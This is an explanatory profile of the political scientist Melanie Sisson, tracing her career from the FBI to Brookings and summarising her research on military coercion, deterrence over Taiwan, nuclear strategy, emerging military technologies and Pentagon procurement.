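# Melanie Sisson: career and work on deterrence, nuclear weapons and military AI

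## Who is Melanie Sisson, and what career led to Brookings?

Melanie W. Sisson is an American political scientist who studies how states use their armed forces to influence one another. She is a senior fellow in the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, D.C. According to Brookings' *Melanie W. Sisson*, her research covers the use of force in international politics, deterrence strategies, U.S. defense policy and military uses of new technology. Her current work is mainly about American nuclear strategy and what part nuclear weapons play in the country's foreign policy.

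An earlier, undated biography in TWC's *National Security Seminar Schedule* lists Sisson's main subject as the Defense Department's adoption of artificial intelligence, both for fighting and for running the department. Sisson also wrote a paper for the Defense Department in 2021 on how emerging technologies might affect nuclear deterrence. By 2026 Sisson's emphasis had shifted to nuclear questions. In January Brookings published Sisson's article "Against nuclear stoicism, or the wisdom of fear", and in February Sisson moderated the panel on the way forward for U.S. nuclear policy at a forum held by Brookings (2026).

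A few terms recur in this work. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect a worse result from acting than from holding back. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that an attack would fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the attack's gains. An island that fears invasion practices denial when it buys missiles to sink landing ships. Friendly countries practice punishment when they threaten ruinous sanctions if the invasion happens.

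Military coercion means using or threatening limited force, short of war, to prevent another state from doing something or to change what it is already doing. Command and control refers to the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. A Track II dialogue is a set of unofficial talks between experts from different countries.

### The FBI, 2003–2005

Sisson earned a bachelor's degree in international relations from Tufts University in 1999 and a master's in international affairs, specializing in security studies, from Columbia University in 2003, according to the CV that Brookings posted in February 2025. The first job on that CV is as an intelligence analyst at FBI headquarters, from December 2003 to May 2005. Sisson held the job as a Presidential Management Fellow, under a federal program that recruits people with new graduate degrees.

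The FBI was then trying to become an agency that could warn of attacks as well as build criminal cases, and it needed analysts to do that. Its budget for fiscal year 2004 paid for 787 additional analyst positions, but with three months of the year left it had hired only 22 percent of that number, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2005) found in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train, and Retain Intelligence Analysts*. The bureau also struggled to keep its analysts. Until shortly before the end of 2004, it was losing nearly as many as it hired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exodus of Staff Hobbles the FBI*, and many went to other intelligence agencies such as the CIA.

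Sisson was one of the analysts who left the FBI, and explained why in the Washington Post. The inspector general, Glenn Fine, had told Congress that the bureau should stop giving analysts unrelated chores and should offer them better incentives to stay. Sisson (2005), in *The FBI's 2nd-Class Citizens*, agreed with both recommendations but thought they did not address the cause. "It wasn't the photocopying or the lack of promotion potential," Sisson wrote. The problem was that the FBI had hired analysts quickly, before working out how to supply them with anything to analyze.

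According to the article, some people with the title "All Source Analyst" in Sisson's division had no internet access at their desks and no connection to the email and internal networks of the wider intelligence community. No policy required field offices to send case reports to the analysts who covered the subject. Analysts therefore saw investigative material only if they cultivated agents personally, which is hard to do from headquarters when the threats are spread across the country and abroad. Sisson argued that this arrangement produced poor intelligence and signaled to analysts that the bureau still valued the agent and the case above all. She proposed giving analysts more authority and resources, and a dependable flow of information from the operational side.

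The audit and the newspaper report support the premise that the FBI struggled to build an analytic staff, but the diagnosis rests only on one former employee's experience in one division. The diagnosis and the simpler explanation, that the CIA was hiring, could both be true, because an analyst who has to ask for case files has more reason to take a better offer.

### RAND, 2005–2014

Sisson went from the FBI to the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its defense work for government sponsors, and stayed until 2014 as a senior national security project associate. All the RAND publications on Sisson's CV are co-authored. The two earliest, both from 2007, concern terrorism. *Breaching the Fortress Wall*, written with Brian Jackson and others, is about terrorists' efforts to get around defensive technologies.

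The other 2007 study asked what al Qaeda expected to gain by attacking the United States, on the reasoning that the answer would suggest which targets it would choose. Libicki, Chalk and Sisson (2007), in *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences*, set out four hypotheses:

- Coercion: al Qaeda wants to inflict pain, above all casualties, to frighten the United States into changes of policy such as withdrawal from the Islamic world.
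- Damage: it wants to weaken the U.S. economy, and with it the American capacity to intervene.
- Rally: it attacks to attract recruits and supporters.
- Franchise: local jihadists pursue their own agendas, with at most some support and encouragement from al Qaeda.

The team checked each hypothesis against 14 major attacks, a structured survey of terrorism experts and al Qaeda's own statements. The coercion and damage hypotheses fitted best, and the rally hypothesis fitted less well. The franchise hypothesis matched most of the attacks after September 11, 2001, but the team thought it might be little help in predicting the next attack on American soil unless franchises were active there. Fourteen attacks is a small sample, and the experts presumably formed their opinions partly from the same attacks and statements, so the three tests are not fully independent.

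In 2009 Sisson and Lynn E. Davis, a former under secretary of state for arms control, published *A Strategic Planning Approach* with RAND. They argued that U.S. strategy documents gave only general directions. They defined a strategy as a ranked set of means directed at a goal concrete enough to guide operations. They proposed four steps: define the goal, list the available means, build alternative strategies that rank those means differently, and help policymakers choose.

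Davis and Sisson tried the method on counterterrorism. The goal was to prevent "psychologically significant" attacks inside the United States by al Qaeda and similar groups, meaning attacks with tens of casualties or frequent smaller ones. They then asked RAND's experts which ways of achieving this deserved priority. The answers differed depending on what each expert thought al Qaeda needed most, and this disagreement led to three strategies.

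| What al Qaeda most needs | Overall approach | Core means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An active network with resources and communications | Disrupt the groups' activities through counterterrorism operations | Help friendly governments to act against the groups on their own |
| Territory in which to plan, train and gather resources | Deny safe havens and resources | Help states extend government, infrastructure and security across their territory |
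| Leaders and recruits with the motivation for violence | Reduce the influence of people who spread jihadist ideas | Exploit weak theological justifications for violence, disrupt and capture motivational leaders, encourage defections |

Davis and Sisson presented this as an illustration and recommended none of the three. A policymaker who knows which need is primary can choose a strategy on that basis, but the experts disagreed about which need is primary, and the method doesn't settle that. Davis and Sisson also suggested testing how well a strategy fits al Qaeda's record, whether the group has or will soon have the capability in question, and whether the United States could carry the strategy out.

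Davis and Sisson also acknowledged that departments resist ranking because somebody loses money and freedom of action, so the president's national security adviser would have to drive the process. They thought that even if the government ended up pursuing every means at once, it would at least have chosen to do so.

The 2012 study, *U.S. Overseas Military Presence*, applied similar reasoning to bases. Davis led a team of five, including Sisson, and the U.S. Air Force paid for the work through RAND's research center for the service. The team objected that the American global posture was simply the sum of what each regional commander had defined as necessary. They also objected to designing it around protection of the "global commons" (air, sea and space outside any state's control), which one appendix criticizes as "confusing means with ends".

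They started instead from seven U.S. security interests and identified three as the likely main reasons for future military presence abroad: protecting allies and partners from hostile states, promoting U.S. influence in key regions, and discouraging arms races. For each, they collected scholars' and officials' competing views of what troops abroad accomplish. Some argue that deterring China or Iran requires forces stationed nearby, while others argue that it depends on how quickly and strongly the United States can respond, wherever its forces are based. They add in a footnote that a display of conventional superiority may push weaker states toward unconventional weapons and stronger ones toward space and cyber capabilities.

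The team combined these views into five postures, which ranged from keeping most forces at home to keeping forces deployed in every region. Those in between favored Asia, the Middle East or a larger role for allies. Each has advantages. For example, forces based in the United States are less exposed to Chinese and Iranian missiles, while keeping existing bases avoids the risk of giving one up and being unable to return. The team endorsed no posture. It asked participants in the debate to state their assumptions about what presence does, and conceded that nobody can test those assumptions empirically because they concern how adversaries and friends will behave.

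*Looming Strategic Choices for U.S. Overseas Military Presence* (2012), RAND's announcement of the results, reported that bringing forces home may save the Air Force little unless it also gets rid of the aircraft and the people. This went against a popular argument of the time. The analysis did not cover whether the Air Force would make those cuts.

During these years, Sisson studied for a doctorate at the University of Colorado at Boulder, earning a master's degree in political science in 2009 and a PhD in international relations and political theory in 2013. She also co-authored two articles in political theory, one with Steve Vanderheiden in 2010 on ecotourism and social and environmental justice, and one with Martin DeNicolo in 2015 on how social contract theory can do justice to disabled people.

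### Denver and the Stimson Center, 2015–2020

Sisson then worked outside national security from 2015 to 2018, at the Mental Health Center of Denver, a nonprofit. The CV lists the job as manager of information strategy, and the Brookings biography describes the work as program evaluation. The CV lists no publications for 2016 or 2017.

In April 2018, the Stimson Center, a nonpartisan policy research organization in Washington, hired Sisson to lead its new Defense Strategy and Planning program. The center said the program would give decisionmakers objective analysis of how best to use U.S. military forces for foreign policy and security ends (Stimson Center, 2018). Sisson described it as part of a tradition of work on that question led by Stimson's co-founder, Barry Blechman.

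The program focused on how states use their forces when they are not at war. It held public discussions on American competition "short of war" with Russia and with China, and on covert conflict, according to event notices from the Stimson Center. Its main product was the 2020 book *Military Coercion and U.S. Foreign Policy*, which Sisson edited with Blechman and James Siebens. Sisson also worked on the military use of AI with the UN's disarmament office and the Stanley Center, a peace and security foundation.

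Sisson also wrote journalism in 2018, defending the cost of NATO and criticizing Defense Secretary James Mattis over women in combat. In *Amazon in Crystal City*, published the same year, Sisson warned that Amazon's decision to open offices near the Pentagon could harm the national security agencies unless Congress and the Defense Department responded quickly.

Sources differ on Sisson's rank at Stimson. The April 2018 announcement gives "Senior Associate". The National Interest, which published the NATO article later that year, gives "Senior Fellow" in its author note, *Melanie W. Sisson*. So do a Stimson event notice, which adds "director", and the CV that Brookings posted in August 2021, while the 2025 CV gives "Fellow and Director". Sisson most likely started as a senior associate and was promoted early. The Stimson Center's page for former staff, *Melanie W. Sisson*, also lists "Nonresident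 Fellow", a title for people who work mainly elsewhere, so Sisson probably held it after leaving in 2020. Siebens later took over the work, which became a project within Stimson's Reimagining U.S. Grand Strategy program, according to KEI's *James Siebens*.

### Govini and Brookings, from 2020

Sisson spent 2020 and 2021 as vice president of analysis at Govini, which Brookings describes as an early-stage company in AI and machine learning for national security. Govini sells the Defense Department data and software for analyzing topics such as spending, the health of the industrial base and emerging technologies, according to a company description in The Org's *Seanna Senior*. Neither CV lists a publication under Govini's name. Working for a Pentagon supplier was a useful vantage point for Sisson, who would soon write about why the Pentagon has trouble buying new technology.

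Brookings hired Sisson as a fellow in 2021. Brookings (2024) still listed Sisson as a fellow at its Knight Forum on Geopolitics on October 2, 2024, as did *Project Atom 2024*, a collection on nuclear deterrence published that November (Williams, Younis and colleagues, 2024). The promotion to senior fellow therefore came between November 2024 and early February 2025, the date of a CV that applies the newer title to the whole period since 2021.

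Much of Sisson's work at Brookings involves speaking to officials. In February 2022, Sisson briefed U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, on how new technologies might affect deterrence. A year later, Sisson testified to the House Armed Services Committee at a hearing on the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. Sisson has also hosted public conversations with the heads of the Army, Air Force, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, lectured at the Army War College, and debated at the Council on Foreign Relations whether the United States should defend Taiwan.

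Brookings also discloses that Sisson is a consultant to the Defense Department and, until January 29, 2025, consulted for STR, a Boston company that the TWC biography calls a national security AI firm. These ties, like the earlier post at Govini, are relevant to Sisson's writing on how the Pentagon should buy and use AI, although nothing in the public record suggests that they determined any of its conclusions. The remaining tie is a seat on the advisory council of the North Rhine-Westphalian Academy for International Affairs in Bonn, Germany. In November 2022 Sisson gave a talk on "The AI Arms Race" for the academy in Berlin, at the invitation of the region's state secretary.

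## What does Sisson argue about military force, deterrence and nuclear weapons?

Sisson treats military threats as a form of communication. Opponents act on the costs they expect, so a threat works only if they understand it and care about what they would lose. Sisson developed this view in the Stimson Center book on military coercion, and later used the book's data to argue against a popular approach to protecting Taiwan.

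### When force short of war succeeds

Sisson, Siebens and Blechman wrote *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) to help officials decide when to use military coercion. They modeled it on *Force Without War*, a 1978 study by Blechman and Stephen Kaplan, for which Blechman's team found more than 200 incidents since 1946 in sources such as ships' logs and command histories. Decades later, officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff rediscovered the study and came to Stimson to discuss it. In a public discussion with Sisson, Blechman recalled telling them that it described the Cold War world (Brookings, *How the United States Can Use Force Short of War*, transcript, 2020).

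The new study covers more than 100 incidents between January 1991 and June 2018. The editors left out everything connected with the War on Terror. Each incident involved a challenge to American interests, a decision to respond with the armed forces, a stated objective and an identifiable target that had a choice. The 1999 Kosovo war counts as coercion, because the bombing was meant to make the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević decide to pull out. Operation Desert Storm in 1991 does not count, because the United States was going to drive Iraq out of Kuwait whatever Saddam Hussein decided. Coercion by this definition can be violent, and American forces attacked something in 21 of the incidents.

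The researchers counted an incident as a success if the target complied with the American demand. The United States made demands of 14 countries, which the researchers sorted into eight kinds, such as not taking territory or not harming civilians. They took each objective from what American leaders said at the time, without judging whether it was sensible, and ignored larger ambitions such as making Haiti democratic. This keeps the coding consistent, but some incidents counted as successes may have been part of policies that failed overall.

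By this measure, American coercion failed as often as it succeeded, according to the Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020), a summary of the book. The success rate varied widely with the goal. Michael O'Hanlon, who moderated the Brookings discussion, cited rates of 92 percent for preserving allies' territory and 17 percent for changing a regime. The gap is unsurprising because a government told not to invade can comply by doing nothing, and may never have planned to invade, whereas a ruler told to leave office has to give up power.

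Two scholars at the University of Maryland, Jacob Aronson and Paul Huth, ran the statistical analysis. They estimated how each factor affected the chance of success while holding the others constant. Sisson gave these results at Brookings:

| Factor | Effect on the chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Moving forces into the region from outside | Raises it |
| Making specific demands | Raises it |
| Divided control of the White House and Congress | Raises it |
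| Sanctions, whether already in place or added later | Lowers it |
| Vague public threats | Lowers it |
| A presidential election year | Lowers it |
| Size of the American force already in the region | No detectable effect |
| High-level diplomatic talks | No detectable effect |
| Bombing and other attacks | No detectable effect |

Sisson explains most of the pattern by arguing that opponents look for evidence of resolve. Sending new troops shows resolve in a way that keeping troops in a country for decades does not. Opponents also have more reason to think the United States is committed to an operation when rival parties in Washington agree on it. Sanctions, however, may suggest that the Americans would rather not fight.

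Sisson and Blechman both described the results as causal, which is too strong. Holding other factors constant helps only with the factors that somebody has measured. Presidents may well impose sanctions in the disputes that are hardest to settle, in which case sanctions would be associated with failure even if they did no harm. Sisson raised the same possibility about bombing, noting that a conflict that reaches that point probably involves two very determined sides.

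The result about existing forces comes only from cases in which somebody had already challenged the United States. If American troops in South Korea prevent most challenges, those successes never enter the data. Sisson said that the study leaves out this "general deterrence". Blechman nevertheless thought the result very relevant to the debate about keeping troops in Germany and South Korea. It is relevant to what those troops contribute once a crisis starts, but it doesn't show how many crises they prevent.

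The findings also conflict somewhat on what kind of force to send. Sisson said that moving forces in helps whatever their type, and Blechman added that a group of amphibious ships worked as well as an aircraft carrier. But the Stimson Center reports that the type of force matters when weak and strong targets are considered separately. Against weak states, ships and aircraft improve the odds and ground troops worsen them. Against strong states the reverse is true, perhaps because ground troops act as a tripwire, while a few more ships hardly change the expected losses from a war.

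This matters for the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1999, which Sisson picked out as a model, because China is a strong state. Taiwan's leaders had made statements at odds with the One China policy, and China responded with exercises and missile firings. In Sisson's account, American officials all gave the same message, the US government increased arms sales to Taiwan, and two carrier groups moved into the surrounding seas without taking up threatening positions. Sisson admired how well these measures fitted together. Judging by the book's own numbers, though, the carriers were probably not what made the response work.

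Published comments on the method are mostly favorable, though the publisher selected the praise quoted here. On the publisher's page for *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, O'Hanlon praises the book for measuring tangible effects and making claims that evidence could disprove. The page also quotes Wilberto Sanchez of the Air War College, who reviewed the book for H-Net in January 2022 and thought it explored its theme successfully. In the discussion with Sisson and Blechman, O'Hanlon was more critical, noting that eight or ten countries account for much of the data, so the lessons may not apply to new opponents. He was somewhat reassured that Russia, China and North Korea are among those eight or ten.

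### The case against denial over Taiwan

Two years later Sisson applied this research to the question of how to stop China from taking Taiwan by force. *Taiwan and the Dangerous Illogic of Deterrence by Denial* (Sisson, 2022) argued for deterrence by punishment rather than deterrence by denial, which many American strategists favored.

Sisson first compares what happens when each strategy fails. If China attacks despite a policy of denial, the United States is immediately at war with a nuclear power, because denial is a promise to block the attack. If China attacks despite a policy of punishment, the United States carries out the punishment it threatened and can still decide whether to fight. Sisson thinks the United States has the means to attempt either strategy, so officials should choose based on how much Taiwan's present status is worth to the United States and how likely each strategy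 is to fail.

Sisson accepts that the United States has good reasons to want Taiwan to stay democratic and friendly to the West, but does not consider these vital interests. Advocates of a strategy of denial warn that American allies would lose faith if Taiwan fell. Sisson answers that research gives little support to the idea that credibility carries over from one commitment to another. She adds that the United States has formal treaties with Japan, South Korea and others but only an informal relationship with Taiwan. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was not a NATO member, seemed to increase demand for formal alliances with the United States.

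Advocates also fear that China would dominate the region and shut out American business. Sisson replies that the United States does not depend heavily on trade with East and Southeast Asia and that companies adapt, as chipmakers were already doing by investing in manufacturing outside Taiwan. She argues that nobody can know whether Taiwan's fall would be harmless, and that a guess is a poor reason to accept a high risk of nuclear war.

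Between 1991 and 2018, the United States used its military in more than 80 attempts at deterrence. Thirty-five responded to fears that someone would seize territory, and in 32 of those the target held back. The size of the American force nearby made no significant difference. Sisson concludes that the United States doesn't need to show that it would win a war in order to prevent this kind of aggression, and that the prospect of military losses, a hostile population and international reprisals is probably enough.

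Sisson adds that denial depends on China and the United States reaching similar conclusions about who would win. States conceal their strength, leaders misread what they do see, and some have gone to war when defeat was nearly certain. Preparing for a big war could make things worse, because forces on high alert are more likely to react under pressure and the two governments communicate badly. It would also be expensive and would leave the Pentagon less able to act elsewhere.

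Instead of denial, Sisson proposes arming Taiwan so that China would suffer heavy losses in an invasion, and preparing sanctions with allies that would damage Chinese finance and industry. The coalition could also restrict China's access to semiconductors and energy. The strategy allows for limited American military operations if they aim to add to China's losses. Sisson thinks this response would be worthwhile even after deterrence had failed, because it would show that the United States was still prepared to defend the international order.

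In the paper, Sisson argues mainly against Elbridge Colby, a defense strategist who wrote *The Strategy of Denial* (2021). Sisson quotes him defining the task as denying China "the ability to invade and hold Taiwan". The argument Sisson is answering is that losing Taiwan would damage American credibility and help China dominate Asia, and that a dominant China would then organize the region's trade at America's expense. If that is right, Taiwan is worth a great deal of risk, and the Pentagon should keep its forces for the Pacific. In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, Colby and Oriana Skylar Mastro wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Ukraine was a distraction from Taiwan.

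Colby and Sisson want the same outcome but disagree about the stakes and what would deter Beijing. The best reason to side with Colby is that China may want Taiwan badly enough to accept the consequences of invading. Sisson's strategy accepts that an invasion might succeed. If it did, the option of going to war later would be less useful than it sounds, because driving an army off an island is generally harder than stopping it from landing.

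The 32 cases don't settle the matter either. As Sisson says, the United States had overwhelming conventional superiority during those years. A government that held back may have feared punishment or expected to lose, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. Few of those governments can have wanted the territory as much as Beijing wants Taiwan. The finding that nearby forces made no difference is a better argument against denial, although, as noted, the data don't cover the challenges that those forces prevented.

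The reliance on sanctions can be reconciled with the finding that sanctions make military coercion less effective. That finding concerns sanctions the United States had already imposed, whereas here the United States would only threaten them, which gives China something to lose by attacking. But the book's results provide no evidence that threatened sanctions deter. At Brookings, Sisson had stressed that the study did not examine sanctions as a policy in their own right.

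The two strategies also overlap in practice. An anti-ship missile in Taiwan both increases the losses China would suffer in an invasion and makes the invasion more likely to fail, so Colby could support much of what Sisson wants to sell to Taiwan. And even limited American operations in Taiwan's defense would mean fighting China, which weakens the contrast between a strategy that leads straight to war and one that leaves a choice.

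American policy has since moved further from Sisson's position. A March 2026 Brookings paper by the foreign policy analyst David Sacks reports that the United States has embraced denial, which he describes as convincing Beijing that it cannot get what it wants by force "at an acceptable cost", though that phrase includes some of the logic of punishment. Sacks expects the loss of Taiwan to push some allies toward getting their own nuclear weapons and others toward accommodation with China. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, sounded closer to Sisson at a February 2026 forum. According to Brookings' *US Policy in a Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), he said that China must believe an attack would go very badly for it, and he expected even a minimal response to include a worldwide trade boycott.

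Sisson treats Taiwan as part of a larger contest. In the opening chapter of the 2020 book, Sisson and colleagues described international competition as a struggle to set the rules that other states follow, by rewarding those that comply and penalizing those that don't. Sisson's later work on the rivalry with China includes the February 2023 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee and "Victory is not an Option", an October 2024 contribution to a collection on the goals of China policy. Routledge published Sisson's book *The United States, China, and the Competition for Control* in 2025, according to Sisson's CV.

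### Nuclear weapons

The Taiwan paper rests on Sisson's view that there was little reason to think a war between the United States and China would stay conventional. That September, in *Managing the Risks of US-China War*, O'Hanlon, Sisson and Talmadge (2022) argued that any strategy for deterring an attack on Taiwan had to fit American interests and capabilities and be clear about how to prevent nuclear escalation if war broke out anyway.

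Project Atom 2024, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), starts after that prevention has failed. It asked experts for competing strategies of intra-war deterrence, meaning ways to keep an enemy from escalating once a war has begun. *Challenges of Deterrence and Security upon Nuclear Use* (2024), by Christopher Ford, one of the contributors, describes the scenario they worked from, in which Russia and China use nuclear weapons against the United States and its allies at nearly the same time, in two separate regional wars. The project produced five alternative strategies, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2024). Sisson contributed "Basis and Elements of a Strategy for Multiparty, Intra-War Nuclear Deterrence".

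The scenario is much harder than ordinary deterrence. A weak response to the first nuclear strike could invite a second, but a response that threatens the enemy's survival could leave it with no reason to hold back. Each of the two opponents also watches what happens to the other. A reply meant to calm Russia might look weak to China, and forces the United States commits in Europe are not available in Asia. The coercion study is only a loose guide here, because nobody used a nuclear weapon between 1991 and 2018.

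At Brookings in 2020, Sisson worried that the United States and its rivals were losing the means to understand one another. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had built an extensive network of treaties and regular talks. Most of what remained of that network with Russia was being dismantled, and the United States had never had anything comparable with China. Sisson feared that minor confrontations could escalate far beyond what either side intended.

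Thomas Wright, who wrote the chapter on Russia in Sisson's coercion book, was in government when the war in Ukraine raised the risk of nuclear use. He said at a 2026 Brookings forum that in 2022 he and his colleagues feared Russia would use a nuclear weapon if its army faced collapse. They had thought a good deal about protecting allies from a nuclear attack, but much less about protecting a country to which the United States had no treaty obligation. They warned Moscow that the consequences would be catastrophic. Wright believes the warnings had some effect, though he admits it is unclear why Russia held back, and the front lines also stabilized. Sisson wrote about the war in "Russia, Ukraine, the United States, and the End of Imagination", which Brookings published in August 2024.

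Sisson's latest essay on the subject, *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear* in Liberties, is about how people live with the danger of nuclear war. It opens with a curse that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger reportedly uttered in 1983 as he ordered a massive strike on the Soviet Union at the end of a war game. Sisson then observes that the world has known for eighty years that a few states could destroy civilization in an instant, and has mostly got used to it. She compares this to the way people get used to the possibility of a car accident or a shark attack, which they know about but rarely feel is close. As the title makes clear, she thinks fear would be wiser. The comparison describes the psychology well, but the risks are very different in scale, since a nuclear war could leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

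Nuclear dangers had increased by the time of the forum in February 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had just expired, leaving both arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in about 50 years. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 and was on course to reach 1,000 by 2030.

Sisson moderated the panel on what the United States should do about this, so her part of the Brookings transcript is mostly questions. Caitlin Talmadge, a professor at MIT, pointed out that the United States was still replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers under a plan from 2010, when relations with Russia were better and China's arsenal was small. She suggested considering extra warheads for existing land-based missiles and reopening submarine launch tubes that the military had closed under arms control. Sisson asked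 how anyone could tell how many weapons were enough. Talmadge said she suspected that a serious review would lead to a number modestly above the 1,550 deployed warheads in the current plan, though it was not a matter of adding up the warheads of Russia, China and North Korea.

O'Hanlon was not ready to support the increase. He thought the United States still had far too many warheads, and he distrusted the methods planners use to match them to targets. Those methods had once helped produce arsenals of 30,000 warheads on each side. He mainly wanted to keep Russia and China from believing they had an advantage.

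## What does Sisson say technology can do for defense and for competition with China?

Sisson thinks new technology can do more to prevent a war with China than to win one. For example, it could help the Pentagon learn how Chinese forces react to American moves. But she doubts that better weapons deter anyone by themselves, and in 2021 she published two papers on how such weapons could make war more likely.

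### How new weapons affect deterrence

The first paper, *War is interested in you*, is a short essay for Brookings published the day before the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Its title comes from a warning that the scholar Richard Betts gave Sisson's class at Columbia a few days before the attacks. Sisson disagrees that building up high-tech conventional forces is the best way for the United States to deter China and Russia. She supports adopting machine learning, autonomous systems and hypersonic missiles, but warns that opponents may misread what the new weapons are for, especially while the technology is changing quickly. She also warns that leaders with better weapons may use force on problems it can't solve, a mistake she thinks the United States made in Afghanistan.

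Sisson therefore wants planners to look for ways a strategy could cause a war, instead of assuming it will deter one. The essay does not name any weapon the United States should give up, so it is hard to tell how much this approach would change in practice.

Sisson wrote the second paper, *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence* (2021), for the Defense Department that November. It starts from the principle of second strike, which holds that nuclear deterrence works as long as each side believes the other could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back. States protect this ability by hardening missile silos, launching quickly, spreading their weapons out or hiding them, above all in submarines. A technology is therefore dangerous if it helps an enemy find those weapons or stop them from launching. By this test, Sisson finds hypersonic missiles less worrying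 than AI.

Because hypersonic missiles fly lower than ballistic missiles and can maneuver, some people fear that they will evade detection and missile defenses and arrive with little warning. Sisson notes that experts disagreed on whether they can. Even if they can, the easiest targets are missiles in silos, which were vulnerable long before hypersonic weapons existed, and American submarines and bombers could still retaliate. The argument is stronger for submarines, since bombers on the ground need some warning to get away.

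Surveillance is a more serious problem. Sensors collect ever more data, AI searches through it, and uncrewed vehicles carry the sensors into places where people can't stay for long. These technologies make it easier to find and track mobile launchers and, eventually, submarines. A country with few nuclear weapons then has reason to build more, spread them out and put more at sea. Sisson saw China expanding its arsenal and submarine force in this way.

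The most immediate threat is to nuclear command and control. Attackers could use AI to break into its computer networks and try to block a launch or redirect the weapons. An attacker who believes this has worked no longer expects retaliation, so deterrence can fail even if the attack did not succeed. Sisson found no public information on whether anyone had tried it.

Sisson recommends modernizing bombers and submarines, building backups into the command networks, and negotiating agreements that ban attacks on those networks and limit surveillance. The limits on surveillance would probably be the hardest to negotiate and check, because the satellites and software used for it also have many ordinary uses.

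Later writers disagree about how bad the outlook is. *Emerging Technologies and Challenges to Nuclear Stability* covers the same danger from surveillance but adds that new technology could also help nuclear forces survive, by deceiving an attacker and by improving communications and warning. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), introducing a set of articles in the Texas National Security Review, are more pessimistic and argue that the assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer hold. This is partly because some new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which creates a reason to strike first. In 2021, Sisson thought technology put pressure on the foundations of nuclear stability without overturning them.

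### Why the Pentagon struggles to buy technology

In the February 2022 article *Why can't the Pentagon buy the cutting-edge technology it needs?*, Sisson argued that the department's real problem is that it "doesn't know what to buy". Technology companies often complain that the Pentagon pays to develop a promising product and then doesn't buy it in quantity. The usual remedy is to simplify the purchasing process, which Sisson, who had come to Brookings from the Pentagon supplier Govini, thought sensible but insufficient.

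Sisson traces this to the Cold War. The United States made up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Easy victories in the 1991 Gulf War and Kosovo seemed to confirm this approach, and the Pentagon got used to thinking of technology as parts for large, expensive platforms, such as the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. Later assessments found that older equipment, weak opponents and favorable terrain had contributed a lot to those victories. The United States could not count on any of this against China.

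Sisson would instead start with the job a technology has to do, which a buyer needs to know even without knowing how the technology works. Her example is the Marine Corps, which had decided that small, scattered units should watch an enemy and move quickly. It could therefore buy the proven MQ-9 Reaper drone, and it stopped seeking funding for a more ambitious one.

Process may matter more than Sisson allows. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that major weapons programs are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, according to The Cipher Brief. Even a buyer with a clear purpose could get something obsolete after that long. But the auditors also praised commercial companies for repeatedly checking their plans against users' needs, which is close to Sisson's advice.

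### Measuring whether deterrence works

In June 2023 Sisson and Dan Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, proposed a use for technology in *A deterrence response monitoring capability for the US Department of Defense*, a paper for Brookings. The proposal follows from Sisson's view of deterrence as communication. She and Patt assume that neither the United States nor China wants a war, so if one starts, it will almost certainly be through misunderstanding or accident. That assumption fits a collision at sea better than a planned invasion of Taiwan, the subject of Sisson's argument against denial.

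Their main example is China's maritime militia, a fleet that claims to be commercial but receives government subsidies and often works alongside the navy. The system would track its boats with four kinds of data:

- signals from the identification transponders that nearly all large commercial ships must carry
- the location of radio transmissions, which can reveal a boat whose transponder is off or giving a false position
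- satellite photographs, which show what type of ship it is
- satellite radar, which works at night and in bad weather

Software would combine these into a history of each boat's movements and learn what is normal. It would alert analysts to anything unusual, such as a boat leaving its regular route. The Pentagon could take some action, see whether the boats departed from their normal pattern, and repeat the test to separate the action's effect from chance. Sisson and Patt compare this to how Facebook estimates which advertisements lead people to buy something.

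Sisson and Patt ask how the militia would respond to a joint exercise by the American and Philippine coast guards. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Analysts watch a disputed reef for six months and find 15 to 25 militia boats there on a normal day. The coast guards then announce an exercise for the following week. Two days later, more boats leave port, some with their transponders off, and radar shows 40 at the reef before the exercise begins.

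Analysts check whether the weather or the start of a fishing season could explain this, and whether boats also gathered at a similar reef where nobody had planned an exercise. They find no other explanation. Months later the coast guards hold a second, unannounced exercise, and the count stays near 20. The analysts suspect that the militia reacts to publicity more than to ships. If so, the coast guards could announce exercises only when they want Beijing to notice.

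Two exercises are far too few to establish this, which is the main weakness of the comparison with Facebook. Sisson and Patt estimate that Facebook served more than 10 trillion advertisements to about 2 billion people in 2020. The Pentagon can hold only a few exercises a year, and other events are always happening in the same week. Sisson and Patt consider the militia's smaller size and greater structure as an audience an advantage. Such an audience is easier to watch, but it also provides fewer cases to learn from.

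The militia could also mislead the system on purpose. Using several kinds of sensor helps against false positions, as Sisson and Patt point out, but not against boats that actually move to create a false impression. A lack of militia activity is also ambiguous, because Beijing may not have cared about the exercise or may have responded elsewhere.

Sisson and Patt estimate that a first experiment would cost $50 million to $90 million a year, compared with about $250 million for Project Maven, the Pentagon's largest central data-analysis program. Each new experiment would need its own models, though later experiments would cost less. The surveillance alone could make the system worth that price, even if the experiments taught commanders little.

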